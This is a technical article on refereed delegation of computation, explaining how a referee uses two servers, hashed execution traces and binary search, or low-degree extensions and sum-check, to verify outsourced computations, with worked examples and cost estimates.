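In 2011, the schemes that did not need an honest server were either limited in scope or required a lot of computation. The single-server proof of 2008 covers only computations that a shallow circuit can perform, and it takes many rounds. Other schemes relied on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) describes an earlier scheme of this type as very efficient once it is running. For a function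 that takes $T$ steps, the client and server exchange two messages and the client's work is polynomial in $\log T$. But a client who wants to run a program only once would save no work, because the client must first do preparation that, as *Achieving Privacy in Verifiable Computation with Multiple Servers* (Ananth, Chandran and colleagues, 2014) points out, takes work proportional to the function itself.

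Single-server proofs have since improved. Ron Rothblum's slides *Secure Outsourcing of Computation* list two protocols in which the client's work is linear in the input length. One is a statistically sound, constant-round proof for polynomial-time computations that use little memory. The other takes one round and covers all polynomial-time computations, but it is only computationally sound, under cryptographic assumptions. These results weaken the theoretical case for a second server, though the work a server must do to produce a proof is still a practical reason to use two.

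Multi-prover proofs also became more practical. *Verifiable computation using multiple provers* (Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues, 2014) presents a design that needs only two provers and handles a wide range of computations. Its implementation, Clover, performed about as well as the best single-server systems of its type, or better, but still had setup overhead.

### Limits of the model

The guarantee depends on one server being honest, but the definition gives no reason why any server would be. Later work on payments and penalties addresses this. Honesty also requires following the program exactly, which a company with its own interests may not do. However, *Refereed Learning*, which Canetti co-wrote, notes that guarantees of this kind often seem to hold even when both provers are merely strategic and have opposing goals. Its evidence is that refereed delegation works in commercial settings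 where telling the truth is rewarded, which is encouraging but not a proof.

An honest server can still return a wrong answer if its machine is faulty. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, classifies the 2011 method as a form of replication and describes the assumption that failures are unrelated as a major drawback of replication algorithms. Refereed delegation is less vulnerable to related failures than majority voting, because a shared bug leads to a wrong answer only if it affects every server.

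The definition also assumes that messages arrive. If a server could stall forever without losing, any cheater could prevent the referee from reaching an answer. A real referee therefore needs a deadline, after which a silent server loses. An honest server with a bad connection may miss that deadline, and the referee would then accept the cheater's answer.

The definition is also limited to a single run of the protocol in isolation. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* replaces it with universal composability, a stricter model in which security must hold even when other protocols run at the same time.

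Finally, the model protects only the correctness of the answer. Every server receives the input in the clear, so the owner of the genome data would have to show it to two companies instead of one. Ananth and colleagues added privacy in 2014, without fully homomorphic encryption or the long preparation. Their two-server protocol, which they call "extremely practical", relies only on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. With more than two servers, they need a stronger assumption if all but one may be corrupt, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption about certain algebraic groups. They don't need it if only a limited fraction of the servers may be corrupt.

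## Binary search over committed execution traces, 2011

The hash-based protocol of 2011 lets a referee find one false step in a run of a trillion steps by comparing a few dozen pairs of digests. The referee then executes that step itself. Canetti and colleagues described the protocol for Turing machines, the standard simple model of a computer. Versions for real software differ mainly in what counts as a step.

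A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head over one cell, and a control state from a short fixed list. At every step, the machine reads the symbol $a$ under the head and looks up $a$ and its current control state $q$ in a table. The table entry $\tau(q, a) = (q', b, s)$ gives the next control state $q'$, the symbol $b$ to write over $a$, and the head's move $s$, which is one cell left, one cell right or none.

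A step changes at most one cell, so a referee who wants to check it only needs to see that cell. The digest of a configuration reflects this. If the head is at position $p$ and the tape has Merkle root $R$, the digest is

$$d = H(q, p, R).$$

In *Verifiable Computation using Smart Contracts*, a set of slides on the protocol, Nabi (2020) uses "reduced configuration" to mean the control state, head position, symbol under the head and Merkle root. The symbol is redundant because the root already binds the server to it.

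### The protocol

The referee can on its own compute the digest of the starting configuration. The tape holds the input followed by blanks, and all blank subtrees of the same height have the same hash. The referee therefore needs about two hashes per input cell and a few dozen more for the blanks, however long the tape is.

1. The referee sends the program and the input to both servers. Each returns its answer, the number of steps its run took and the digest of its final configuration, with Merkle paths that show the answer on the final tape. If the answers agree, the referee accepts and stops.
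2. Otherwise, the referee sets $\ell = 0$ and $r = T$, where $T$ is the length of the run.
3. While $r - \ell > 1$, the referee asks both servers for their digests at the midpoint between $\ell$ and $r$, rounded down. If the digests are equal, the midpoint becomes the new $\ell$. If they differ, it becomes the new $r$.
4. When $r = \ell + 1$, the referee holds one digest $d$ that both servers gave for step $\ell$ and two different digests for step $r$. It asks the servers to open $d$, which means sending $q$, $p$, $R$, the symbol $a$ in cell $p$ and the Merkle path for that cell.
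5. The referee checks that $H(q, p, R) = d$ and that the path leads from $a$ to $R$.
6. It looks up $\tau(q, a) = (q', b, s)$, puts $b$ in place of $a$ and recomputes the root with the same sibling hashes. This gives a new root $R'$ and a new digest $d' = H(q', p + s, R')$.
7. The referee rejects any server whose digest for step $r$ differs from $d'$, and accepts the answer of the server that remains.

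A server that misses a deadline or sends an invalid opening loses at once.

If the servers report different numbers of steps, the referee can treat the shorter run as repeating its last configuration. According to *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the 2011 prototype, Quin, instead searches only up to the end of the shorter run, so a cheater can't prolong the search by claiming a very long run. If both servers give the same digest at that point, the referee opens the digest to check whether the machine has halted.

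### A search over eight steps

In a small example, a machine's configuration is a single number $x$, and each step replaces $x$ with $3x + 1$ modulo 101. The machine starts at 1 and runs for eight steps. The cheating server gets one step wrong, going from 61 to 84, and computes correctly from there.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 20 | 61 | 83 | 48 | 44 |
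| Cheating server | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 20 | 61 | 84 | 51 | 53 |

The servers agree at step 0 and disagree at step 8. The referee asks about step 4, where both report 20, so it searches between steps 4 and 8. At step 6 one server reports 83 and the other 84, which narrows the search to between steps 4 and 6. At step 5 both report 61. These three queries isolate the disagreement to the transition from step 5 to step 6. The referee computes $3 \times 61 + 1 = 184$, which is 83 modulo 101, so it rejects the server that claimed 84 and accepts the other server's step 8 result, 44.

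### Checking one step against a Merkle root

These configurations are small enough to send whole, so the example doesn't show how the referee checks a step on a long tape. A Turing machine that adds 1 to a binary number can show this. It starts at the rightmost digit in a state called *carry*. If it reads 1, it writes 0, moves left and stays in *carry*. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and halts.

Let cells 0 to 7 hold 01011111, which is 95. The honest server finishes after six steps with 01100000, or 96. The cheating server fails to clear cell 5 in the third step and finishes with 01100100, or 100. The referee asks for the digests after step 3, which differ, and then for those after steps 1 and 2, which match. This narrows the dispute to the third step.

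At step 2 the tape reads 01011100 and the head is at cell 5. Let $R_2$ be its root. A server opens the digest by sending *carry*, 5, $R_2$, the symbol 1 and the three siblings on the path from cell 5, which are $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The referee then makes these computations:

- $H(\textit{carry}, 5, R_2)$ equals the digest both servers gave for step 2.
- Hashing upwards from the symbol 1 with the three siblings gives $R_2$, so cell 5 does hold a 1.
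- The table tells the machine to write 0, move to cell 4 and stay in *carry*.
- Hashing upwards from the symbol 0 with the same siblings gives the new root, $R_3$.
- $H(\textit{carry}, 4, R_3)$ equals the honest server's digest for step 3. The cheating server left the tape unchanged, so its digest is $H(\textit{carry}, 4, R_2)$, and the referee rejects it.

The referee never sees the other seven cells, but reusing the siblings ensures that the step didn't alter them. Some later versions open cells under both the old and the new root. The referee must then also compare the siblings on the two paths, or a server could make a correct write and change another cell undetected.

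### Why the honest server wins

The proof relies on the invariant that, throughout the search, both servers have accepted the same digest at $\ell$ and dispute the digest at $r$.

The invariant holds at the start. The referee computed the digest at step 0 itself. The final digests differ because the servers put different answers on their final tapes, and one digest can't open to two different tapes without a hash collision. Each query preserves the invariant, since the midpoint replaces $\ell$ if the digests there agree and $r$ if they differ. Each query shortens the interval, so the search ends with $r = \ell + 1$.

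Suppose one server is honest, so every digest it sends is correct. Both servers sent the same digest at $\ell$, so that digest is correct. The referee opens it, executes the step and gets the correct digest for step $r$, which matches the honest server's. The cheating server sent a different digest for step $r$, so it loses.

This argument holds even if the cheating server has no trace. The server may make up each digest after seeing the honest server's reply, and by choosing when to copy that reply, it can steer the search to any step of the run. The search ends at the last step if the server copies every reply and at the first if it copies none. Wherever the search ends, the cheating server has given a false digest for a step that the referee can execute. The referee must therefore be able to execute every kind of step the machine can take, including those that require the most computation.

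The cheating server can still win if it opens the digest at $\ell$ to a false configuration, which requires a second opening that hashes to the same digest. In the adding machine, it would have to convince the referee that cell 5 held a 0 at step 2. It could then choose a digest for step 3 that follows correctly from that false value, and the referee would reject the honest server.

An efficient cheating server can't find such an opening with noticeable probability. If it could, someone could run it, the honest server and the referee together on one computer and compare the two servers' openings. The two must contain a collision, as a true and a forged membership proof do. Because the honest server runs in polynomial time, the whole experiment does too, so it would be an efficient method for finding collisions, which contradicts the collision resistance of $H$.

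Collisions could also occur by accident. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), who adapted the protocol for the Ethereum blockchain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, warn that for a fixed digest length, accidental collisions become likely once the task is enormous. With 256-bit digests, the danger is remote. A run of $2^{40}$ steps on a machine with four gigabytes of memory involves about $2^{45}$ different hash inputs, even if a server hashes after every step. The chance that any two collide is below one in $10^{50}$.

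Since the referee has no secret information, a public program can take its place. Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022) call such a protocol "full-information" in *Specular*.

### A point of divergence, but not always the first

The search finds a step where the traces go from agreeing to differing, but it may not be the first such step. In the run of $3x + 1$, suppose the cheating server also reports a wrong value, 14, at step 2. It continues correctly from there to 43, then computes step 4 incorrectly to get back to 20.

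| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 20 | 61 | 83 | 48 | 44 |
| Cheating server | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 20 | 61 | 84 | 51 | 53 |

The referee again asks about steps 4, 6 and 5, gets the same replies as before and ends at the step from 5 to 6. It does not detect that the traces first diverged after step 1. This doesn't affect the verdict, but it matters to an engineer tracing a fault to its origin, since the step the search finds may come long after the first error.

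Van den Hooff and colleagues describe Quin as finding the first step in dispute, which is true only if the two traces never match again after they first differ. Their own system, VerSum, does find the first difference. Its servers keep a log of function calls and returns, and each digest covers the whole log up to a given point, not just the machine's current state. If two logs differ in one entry, every digest that covers that entry also differs, so a binary search finds the first difference. In their example, one server's log reads *abcde* and another's reads *abxyz*. The client compares digests of the first two entries, then the first four, then the first three, and finds that the logs first differ at the third entry.

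A Turing machine could get the same property by hashing each configuration together with the previous digest. The servers would then have to compute a digest after every step, which would take far more computation than the run itself. VerSum's log is practical to compute because it leaves out everything that happens inside a function between calls.

### Silence counts as defeat

Once the search has begun, a cheating server's best move may be to stop replying, because it would lose the one-step check. If it does stop, it loses when the deadline passes.

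The deadlines must give the honest server enough time to compute its reply. If it has saved only the starting configuration, the first query makes it rerun half the program. For a program of $2^{40}$ steps, running at a billion steps per second, this takes about nine minutes. The second query needs half that time and the third a quarter, so the deadlines can shrink at the same rate. A cheater who always waits until the last moment can then delay the verdict by little more than the length of one full run, plus network delays.

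### What a dispute costs

Suppose the run takes $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the memory has $2^{32}$ bytes, about 4.3 gigabytes. Let each cell hold 32 bytes, so the Merkle tree has $2^{27}$ leaves, and let digests also be 32 bytes.

The search halves an interval of $2^{40}$ steps until one step is left, which takes 40 rounds. In each round, each server sends a 32-byte midpoint digest, for a total of $40 \times 2 \times 32 = 2{,}560$ bytes. The opening contains a Merkle path of 27 siblings (864 bytes), the cell itself, the root, the control state and the head position, and takes less than a kilobyte. The referee computes 28 hashes to check the path, 28 to get the new root and two for the digests. In total, the referee handles about 3.5 kilobytes of messages and computes 58 hashes, apart from reading the input and checking the final answers.

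Doubling the length of the run adds one round and 64 bytes, and doubling the memory adds one sibling to the path and two hashes. The referee's work in the dispute therefore grows in proportion to $\log T + \log S$, where $S$ is the size of the memory.

Without digests, the servers would have to send whole configurations. Eighty of them total 344 gigabytes, which would take more than seven hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

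If the servers agree, their only extra work is a little hashing to commit to their final configurations, and the referee only checks the paths to the answer.

### Splitting into more than two parts

The referee can use fewer rounds by asking for more digests in each one. It divides the interval into $c$ equal parts, and each server sends the $c - 1$ digests at the inner boundaries. The referee then picks a part where the servers agree at the left end and disagree at the right end, and repeats the procedure on that part. Such a part always exists, for the same reason as before. The search takes $\log T / \log c$ rounds.

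| Parts per round | Rounds | Digests sent | If servers sent whole memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2,560 bytes | 344 gigabytes |
| 32 | 8 | 16 kilobytes | 2.1 terabytes |
| 1,024 | 4 | 262 kilobytes | 35 terabytes |
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 134 megabytes | 18 petabytes |

Binary search sends the least data, but splitting the trace into 1,024 parts each round still sends no more than the file size of a small photograph. Over an ordinary connection with a delay of a tenth of a second per round, the 40 rounds of binary search add four seconds and the four rounds of the 1,024-way search add 0.4 seconds, so the choice hardly matters unless each round is slow or expensive, as it is on a blockchain.

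Teutsch and Reitwießner designed their version for that case. They credit the idea to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and say they later arrived at it independently. In their game, a Challenger disputes an answer that a Solver has posted. Only the Solver sends digests, and the Challenger replies with the number of the first digest that differs from its own. For 1,024 parts, this cuts the data from 262 kilobytes to 131. They note that increasing $c$ helps less as the data for one round approaches a block's capacity.

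In this game the judges test only the Solver's claim. A Challenger who objects to a true digest ends up disputing a correct step and loses. If the Challenger wins, the Solver's answer has been shown to be wrong, but the judges haven't tested any step of the Challenger's own run. The two-server protocol has the same limitation, though less visibly. Its referee accepts the remaining answer by elimination, and that answer is guaranteed to be right only because one server is assumed to be honest.

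### What a dispute costs the servers

A server doesn't know during its first run which configurations the referee will ask about, and it can't store a trillion of them. It can get by with very few. To answer a query, it starts from its saved configuration at $\ell$, runs forward to the midpoint and saves the configuration there. If the digests agree, the midpoint becomes the new starting point. If they don't, the server goes back to the configuration at $\ell$. The queries take

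$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{T}{4} + \frac{T}{8} + \cdots < T$$

steps in total, so the server recomputes at most about one further run. The same bound holds when the referee splits the interval into $c$ parts. The server then runs forward to the last of the $c - 1$ boundaries in each round, and the fractions $(c-1)/c$, $(c-1)/c^2$ and so on also add up to 1.

The sum leaves out the hashing. Building a Merkle tree over $2^{27}$ cells takes about 270 million hashes. For the first 16 queries of the example, the server computes the fewest hashes by rebuilding the tree each time. After that, the stretches between queries are so short that updating only the changed cells takes fewer. The server computes fewer than five billion hashes in total. Each hash takes a processor at least a couple of hundred cycles, so the hashing can take about as much processor time as the rerun, even though the rerun has a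 trillion steps.

A server with enough storage can avoid most of the recomputation by saving configurations during its first run. If it saves $N$ of them at equal intervals, it can answer the first round from storage. It then reruns one of the $N$ segments for the second round, one $N$th of that segment for the third, and so on. Arun and colleagues, who apply this to neural network training, give the recomputed fraction of the run as

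$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \cdots,$$

which is under 6% for $N = 20$ and under 1.1% for $N = 100$. For the parameters of a model with eight billion of them, they put the storage at a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. They drop binary search altogether, because fewer than 100 digests are so cheap to send that the servers may as well send them all in one round.

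An honest server that has to defend its answer therefore does about twice the computation of a single run, plus some hashing, which is far less than the 2011 definition allows.

### What the second server is for

One might try to run the same search with a single server and random choices, which is the cut-and-choose protocol. The server sends the configuration at the midpoint. The referee has no second server's configuration to compare it with, so it tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. After $\log_2 T$ rounds one step is left, and the referee executes it.

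In a long computation, a referee that chooses halves by coin flip almost never catches a server that falsifies a single step. In the run of $3x + 1$, the false step from 5 to 6 is one of eight, and the referee reaches it only if all three flips select the half that contains it, a chance of 1/8. Otherwise, the referee ends up checking a step that the server computed correctly. For $2^{40}$ steps, the chance of catching a single false step is about one in a trillion. To raise it to one half, the referee would have to repeat the protocol about 760 billion times, executing more than two thirds as many steps as the program contains.

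The referee now uses the second server, instead of a coin toss, to choose which half of the trace to search. The second server has its own trace, so the referee can compare the two servers' digests at the midpoint to find a half that still contains a dispute. This raises the chance of reaching the disputed step from $1/T$ to near certainty, and the second server sends only one digest per round during the search. The result resembles the board games of 1988, in which one player names a midpoint and the other chooses the half to attack.

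Guy Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, returned to the single-server version, cut-and-choose. Apart from its error, cut-and-choose is extremely efficient. The honest prover only has to run the program, the messages total about $S \log T$ bits, and the referee needs no cryptography. To repair the error, Rothblum, who designed the 2011 protocol with two coauthors, looked for a protocol about as efficient that misses a cheat only with negligible probability.

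Kilian's 1992 protocol lets a single prover convince the referee in a constant number of rounds, with messages that don't grow with the memory. It relies on collision-resistant hashing, as binary search does, so in principle anyone who trusts the hash function doesn't need a second server. The reason to use one is still that such proofs require so much work from an honest prover.

Rothblum proved that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that one-way functions exist. Almost all of cryptography depends on them. Let $\kappa$ be the security parameter, which sets the strength of the cryptography, and $n$ the length of the input. For any deterministic computation that takes $T$ steps and memory $S$, the theorem gives a protocol with these properties:

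- The number of rounds is polynomial in $\log T$.
- The messages have total length $S$ times a polynomial in $\log T$ and $\kappa$.
- The referee's running time is $S + n$ times a polynomial in $\log T$ and $\kappa$.
- The honest prover's running time is polynomial in $T$ and $\kappa$, and it always convinces the referee.

The protocol also narrows a claim down, but without guessing where the error lies. The prover sends a table of intermediate configurations, with a number of entries polynomial in $\log T$, and claims that the stretches of computation between them join up into one run that starts and ends correctly. The two parties then run what Rothblum calls a honing protocol, which selects at most half of the entries and produces a new claim about the stretches that begin there. They repeat this, halving the amount of computation in question each time, until the referee can check what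 is left. If the old claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too, whereas in cut-and-choose the false part of the claim is lost with probability 1/2 in every round.

For this to work, the old claim must be false by a wide margin. Rothblum measures the margin by the share of table entries that would have to change to make the claim true. The first claim meets this requirement, because if the final answer is wrong, no table can make the claim true. It is harder to keep the margin wide enough from one iteration to the next without letting the claims grow too complicated. Rothblum builds honing protocols for long computations recursively from protocols for short computations, which use an earlier proof system for shallow circuits.

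| Protocol | Servers | Assumption | Chance of catching one false step | Length of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | One | None | $1/T$ | $S \log T$ |
| Kilian, 1992 | One | Collision-resistant hashing | Almost 1 | Polynomial in $\log T$ and $\kappa$ |
| Rothblum, 2026 | One | One-way functions | Almost 1 | $S$ times a polynomial in $\log T$ and $\kappa$ |
| Binary search, 2011 | Two, one of them honest | Collision-resistant hashing | Almost 1 | $\kappa\,(\log T + \log S)$ |

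For the machine with four gigabytes of memory, the 2026 protocol would send at least several gigabytes, while binary search sends 3.5 kilobytes. Its honest prover may also take far longer than $T$ steps, since the theorem bounds its running time only by some polynomial. The result settles which assumptions a single prover needs, but it doesn't make that prover efficient enough to replace two servers in practice.

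Rothblum's techniques also improve the protocols that need no assumption at all. A 2016 protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum had messages that grow with $T^\sigma$, where $\sigma$ can be any small positive constant. The new version brings this down to

$$S \cdot 2^{O(\sqrt{\log T})},$$

which is smaller than any such power of $T$ for long computations, though still larger than any polynomial in $\log T$. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, independently reached a matching bound on the referee's work. They state it for computations that use polynomial memory and take up to $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial. For these, $\log T$ is about $(\log n)^2$, so $2^{O(\sqrt{\log T})}$ is only a polynomial in $n$. A single prover can therefore convince a polynomial-time referee of the result while itself running in time polynomial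 in $T$, and the guarantee holds against cheaters with unlimited computing power.

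## Settling a circuit's output in one round without hashing, 2011 to 2014

Binary search works for any program, but it takes one exchange of messages per halving, and a cheater who can find hash collisions can defeat it. In 2011, two groups found a protocol that takes a single round and is statistically sound, so extra computing power doesn't help a cheater. But the computation must have moderate depth, and the honest servers must do much more computation than with binary search.

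The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each apply AND, OR or NOT to one or two earlier values. The circuit's size $s$ is the number of gates, and its depth $d$ is the length of the longest path from input to output. We arrange the gates in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in layer $d$, so that each gate in layer $i$ takes its values from layer $i+1$. Computations that split into many parallel parts have shallow circuits. For example, a tree can sum a million numbers in 20 stages by adding them in pairs. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti and colleagues, 2013) covers the class NC, whose circuits have polynomial size and a depth of at most some power of $\log n$. The circuits must also be log-space uniform, which means a machine with very little memory can generate them.

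The circuit has a single output bit. If the answer is longer, the referee can first collect both servers' answers, pick a bit on which they differ and run the protocol on the circuit that computes that bit, which adds one exchange.

### Spreading one gate's value over a whole field

A layer can have too many gates for the referee to read, and a small sample would probably miss a single wrong one. Jin considers a referee who starts at the output and, at each gate, follows one of its two inputs at random. If the server has lied about one gate just above the circuit's input, the referee's chance of reaching it can be as low as $2^{-d}$ in a circuit with $d$ layers, or about one in a million for 20 layers.

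The remedy is to encode each layer so that one wrong gate changes almost every symbol of the code. Let $H = \{0, \ldots, h-1\}$ be a small set of numbers inside a large field $F$. Each gate in the layer gets a label of $m$ coordinates from $H$, which places the gates on a grid of $h^m$ points. Write $V(p)$ for the value of the gate with label $p$. The low-degree extension of $V$ is the polynomial

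$$\tilde V(z) = \sum_{p \in H^m} V(p) \prod_{j=1}^{m} \; \prod_{q \in H,\; q \neq p_j} \frac{z_j - q}{p_j - q}.$$

The double product equals 1 at $z = p$ and 0 at every other grid point, so $\tilde V$ agrees with $V$ on the grid, and it is also defined on the rest of $F^m$. Its degree in each variable is at most $h-1$. It is the only such polynomial that agrees with $V$ on the grid, because $h$ values determine a one-variable polynomial of degree at most $h-1$, and we can use this to extend the values from the grid to all of $F^m$ one coordinate at a time.

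Take four gates with labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 and values 1, 0, 1 and 1, and work modulo 101. The formula gives

$$\tilde V(z_1, z_2) = 1 - z_2 + z_1 z_2,$$

whose value at $(3, 5)$ is 11. If a server reports 0 for gate 10, the polynomial becomes $1 - z_1 - z_2 + 2z_1z_2$, whose value at $(3,5)$ is 23. The two differ by $z_1(1 - z_2)$, which is zero only when $z_1 = 0$ or $z_2 = 1$. One wrong gate out of four has changed the code at 10,000 of the 10,201 points.

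Two different polynomials of total degree at most $D$ agree on at most a fraction $D/|F|$ of all points, whatever the number of variables. This is the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, which extends the root-counting argument for one variable. A single random point is therefore very likely to reveal an error anywhere in the layer. However, the referee can't compute $\tilde V$ at that point without knowing all the gates.

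### From one layer to the next

The single-prover protocol of 2008 avoids this by reducing a claim about a value in one layer to a claim about a value in the next. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) give the full version in *Delegating Computation*. Kol and Raz adapted the reduction as follows.

Let $V_i$ be the table of gate values in layer $i$. Every gate is a sum of products of two values from layer $i+1$:

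- AND of gates $w$ and $w'$ is $V_{i+1}(w)\,V_{i+1}(w')$.
- OR is $V_{i+1}(w) + V_{i+1}(w') - V_{i+1}(w)\,V_{i+1}(w')$.
- NOT is $1 - V_{i+1}(w)$.

Kol and Raz give every layer extra gates that always output 1, so that the single terms and the constant become products of two gate values. These gates also fill the unused places on the grid.

If we substitute these expressions into the formula for the low-degree extension, $\tilde V_i(z)$ becomes a sum over pairs of gates in the next layer. Replacing every factor with its own extension gives

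$$\tilde V_i(z) = \sum_{w,\, w' \in H^m} \Phi_i(z, w, w'), \qquad \Phi_i(z, w, w') = \tilde\beta_i(z, w, w')\, \tilde V_{i+1}(w)\, \tilde V_{i+1}(w').$$

The polynomial $\tilde\beta_i$ describes the wiring between the two layers and does not depend on the input. The sum runs over $2m$ variables with values in $H$, and $\Phi_i$ has degree at most $2(h-1)$ in each, so sum-check applies.

With one server, the referee runs sum-check for $2m$ rounds and ends with a claim about $\Phi_i$ at a random pair of points $w$ and $w'$. To test it, the referee needs $\tilde V_{i+1}(w)$ and $\tilde V_{i+1}(w')$. Checking these two values separately would double the number of claims at each layer, giving $2^d$ after $d$ layers. To avoid this, the server sends the polynomial that $\tilde V_{i+1}$ forms along the line through $w$ and $w'$. The referee reads off the two values it needs, then picks a random point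 on the line and carries only the claim at that point to the next layer. At the input layer, the referee itself evaluates the extension of the input.

Goldwasser and colleagues checked the computation layer by layer for two reasons. First, earlier protocols turned the whole computation into one algebraic expression, so the honest prover needed more than polynomial time even for problems that need only logarithmic memory. Second, multi-prover proofs and some written proofs rely on a fixed encoding of the whole computation that the prover can't change later. A single prover in a conversation has made no such commitment, so the referee makes it justify every value it claims for one layer by a value in the next.

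As in sum-check, the referee can reveal its random point on the line only after the server has sent its polynomial. The next layer's sum-check starts from that point, so it can't begin until then. Each layer takes $2m+1$ rounds. If $m = 5$, that is 11 rounds per layer, or 1,100 for a circuit of depth 100.

### The obstacle to a single round

Feige and Kilian's curves and lines settle one sum in one round if both provers know which sum is in dispute. In a layered circuit, the sum for layer $i$ depends on the point $z_i$, so a server answering for that sum would normally need to know $z_i$. But $z_i$ must remain secret from that server because the referee also uses it to test the server's claims about $\tilde V_i$.

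Canetti and colleagues solved this by giving each server a different curve through the secret point. Each server answers for its entire curve, and the referee uses only the answers at the point where the curves meet. Each server knows only its own curve, so it can't tell which point the curves share.

Kol and Raz found a less symmetric solution, in which one server receives a curve through $z_i$ and the other receives $z_i$ itself. They noted in the first version of their paper that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had independently obtained a similar one-round result and had also proposed delegating work to competing clouds. Both groups combined the layered protocol of 2008 with the Feige-Kilian game. The two results cover slightly different classes of circuits. Kol and Raz's basic protocol works for any circuit the referee knows and requires uniformity only to make the referee fast.

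### The questions

When the two servers disagree, the curve server is the one that claims an output of 1 and the line server is the one that claims 0. For layer $i$, let $\Phi_{i,\ell}(z;\, x_1, \ldots, x_\ell)$ be the partial sum of $\Phi_i$ that keeps the first $\ell$ of the $2m$ variables and sums over the others. Then $\Phi_{i,0}(z) = \tilde V_i(z)$, and $\Phi_{i,2m}$ is $\Phi_i$ itself.

The referee prepares all its questions in advance, from the output down to the input. It starts with $z_0 = (0, \ldots, 0)$, the label of the output gate, and a "curve" $Z_0$ that stays at this point. In each layer $i$, it does the following for $\ell = 1, 2, \ldots, 2m$, dropping $i$ from the names of objects that belong to only one layer:

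1. It takes a point $a_{\ell-1}$ with $\ell - 1$ coordinates. For $\ell = 1$ this point is empty. Later, it is the point $D_{\ell-1}(\delta_{\ell-1})$ on the previous line, where $\delta_{\ell-1}$ is a random secret number other than 0.
2. It draws a curve $C_\ell$ of degree at most $h$ that passes through $(a_{\ell-1}, 0), (a_{\ell-1}, 1), \ldots, (a_{\ell-1}, h-1)$ at the parameters $0, 1, \ldots, h-1$, and through a random point at one further parameter.
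3. It picks a random secret number $\gamma_\ell$ outside $H$ and draws a random line $D_\ell$ that starts on the curve, so that $D_\ell(0) = C_\ell(\gamma_\ell)$.

The curve $C_\ell$ passes through exactly the points where the values of $\Phi_{i,\ell}$ add up to $\Phi_{i,\ell-1}(a_{\ell-1})$. The line $D_\ell$ then leads to a new random point for the next partial sum.

After the last line, the referee picks a secret $\delta_{2m}$. The $2m$ coordinates of $D_{2m}(\delta_{2m})$ split into two points $w$ and $w'$ for layer $i+1$. The referee draws a curve $Z_{i+1}$ of degree at most 2 through $w$ at parameter 0, $w'$ at parameter 1 and a random point at parameter 2. It then picks a secret $\zeta_{i+1}$ other than 0 and 1 and uses $z_{i+1} = Z_{i+1}(\zeta_{i+1})$ as the starting point for the next layer.

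### The replies

The client sends all the questions together over private channels. Each server evaluates the circuit, computes the polynomials that the partial sums form along its curves or lines, and sends back their coefficients.

| Server | Receives | Should return |
|---|---|---|
| Curve server | $Z_i$ for every layer | $U_i(r) = \tilde V_i(Z_i(r))$, except for the output layer |
| Curve server | $C_\ell$ for $\ell = 1, \ldots, 2m$ in every layer above the input | $T_\ell(r, t) = \Phi_{i,\ell}(Z_i(r);\, C_\ell(t))$ |
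| Line server | $z_i$ for every layer, and $D_\ell$ for $\ell = 0, \ldots, 2m$ in every layer above the input | $Q_\ell(t) = \Phi_{i,\ell}(z_i;\, D_\ell(t))$ |

The curve server doesn't know which point of $Z_i$ is $z_i$, so it must describe the partial sums for every point, which is why $T_\ell$ has a second variable, $r$. The referee later uses only $r = \zeta_i$. The line $D_0$ has no coordinates, so $Q_0$ is a single number, which the line server claims is $\tilde V_i(z_i)$.

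### Checking from the input upwards

The single-prover protocol starts with a doubtful claim about the output and works down towards the input. Kol and Raz's referee drew up its questions in that order, but it checks the replies in the opposite order. It starts by computing $v_d = \tilde V_d(z_d)$ from the input, which gives it one value it can be sure of. For each layer $i$ from $d-1$ to 0, it then makes these checks:

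1. $U_{i+1}(\zeta_{i+1})$ must equal $v_{i+1}$. If not, the curve server loses.
2. $U_{i+1}(0)$ and $U_{i+1}(1)$ now serve as the values of $\tilde V_{i+1}$ at $w$ and $w'$. The referee multiplies them together and by $\tilde\beta_i(z_i, w, w')$. The result must equal $Q_{2m}(\delta_{2m})$. If not, the line server loses.
3. For $\ell = 2m$, $T_\ell(\zeta_i, \gamma_\ell)$ must equal $Q_\ell(0)$, because the curve and the line meet there. If not, the curve server loses.
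4. The sum $T_\ell(\zeta_i, 0) + \cdots + T_\ell(\zeta_i, h-1)$ must equal $Q_{\ell-1}(\delta_{\ell-1})$, or simply $Q_0$ when $\ell = 1$. If not, the line server loses.
5. The referee repeats steps 3 and 4 for $\ell = 2m-1, \ldots, 1$. It then sets $v_i = Q_0$ and moves up a layer.

When a server loses, the referee accepts the other server's answer. If every check succeeds, it accepts $v_0$ as the output.

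The four gates from the earlier example can illustrate the first check. Suppose $w = (3, 5)$ and $w' = (2, 7)$, where $\tilde V$ has the values 11 and 8. The referee's random curve is

$$Z(r) = (3 - 2r + r^2,\; 5 + r + r^2),$$

and the curve server should return

$$U(r) = r^4 - r^3 + 5r^2 - 8r + 11.$$

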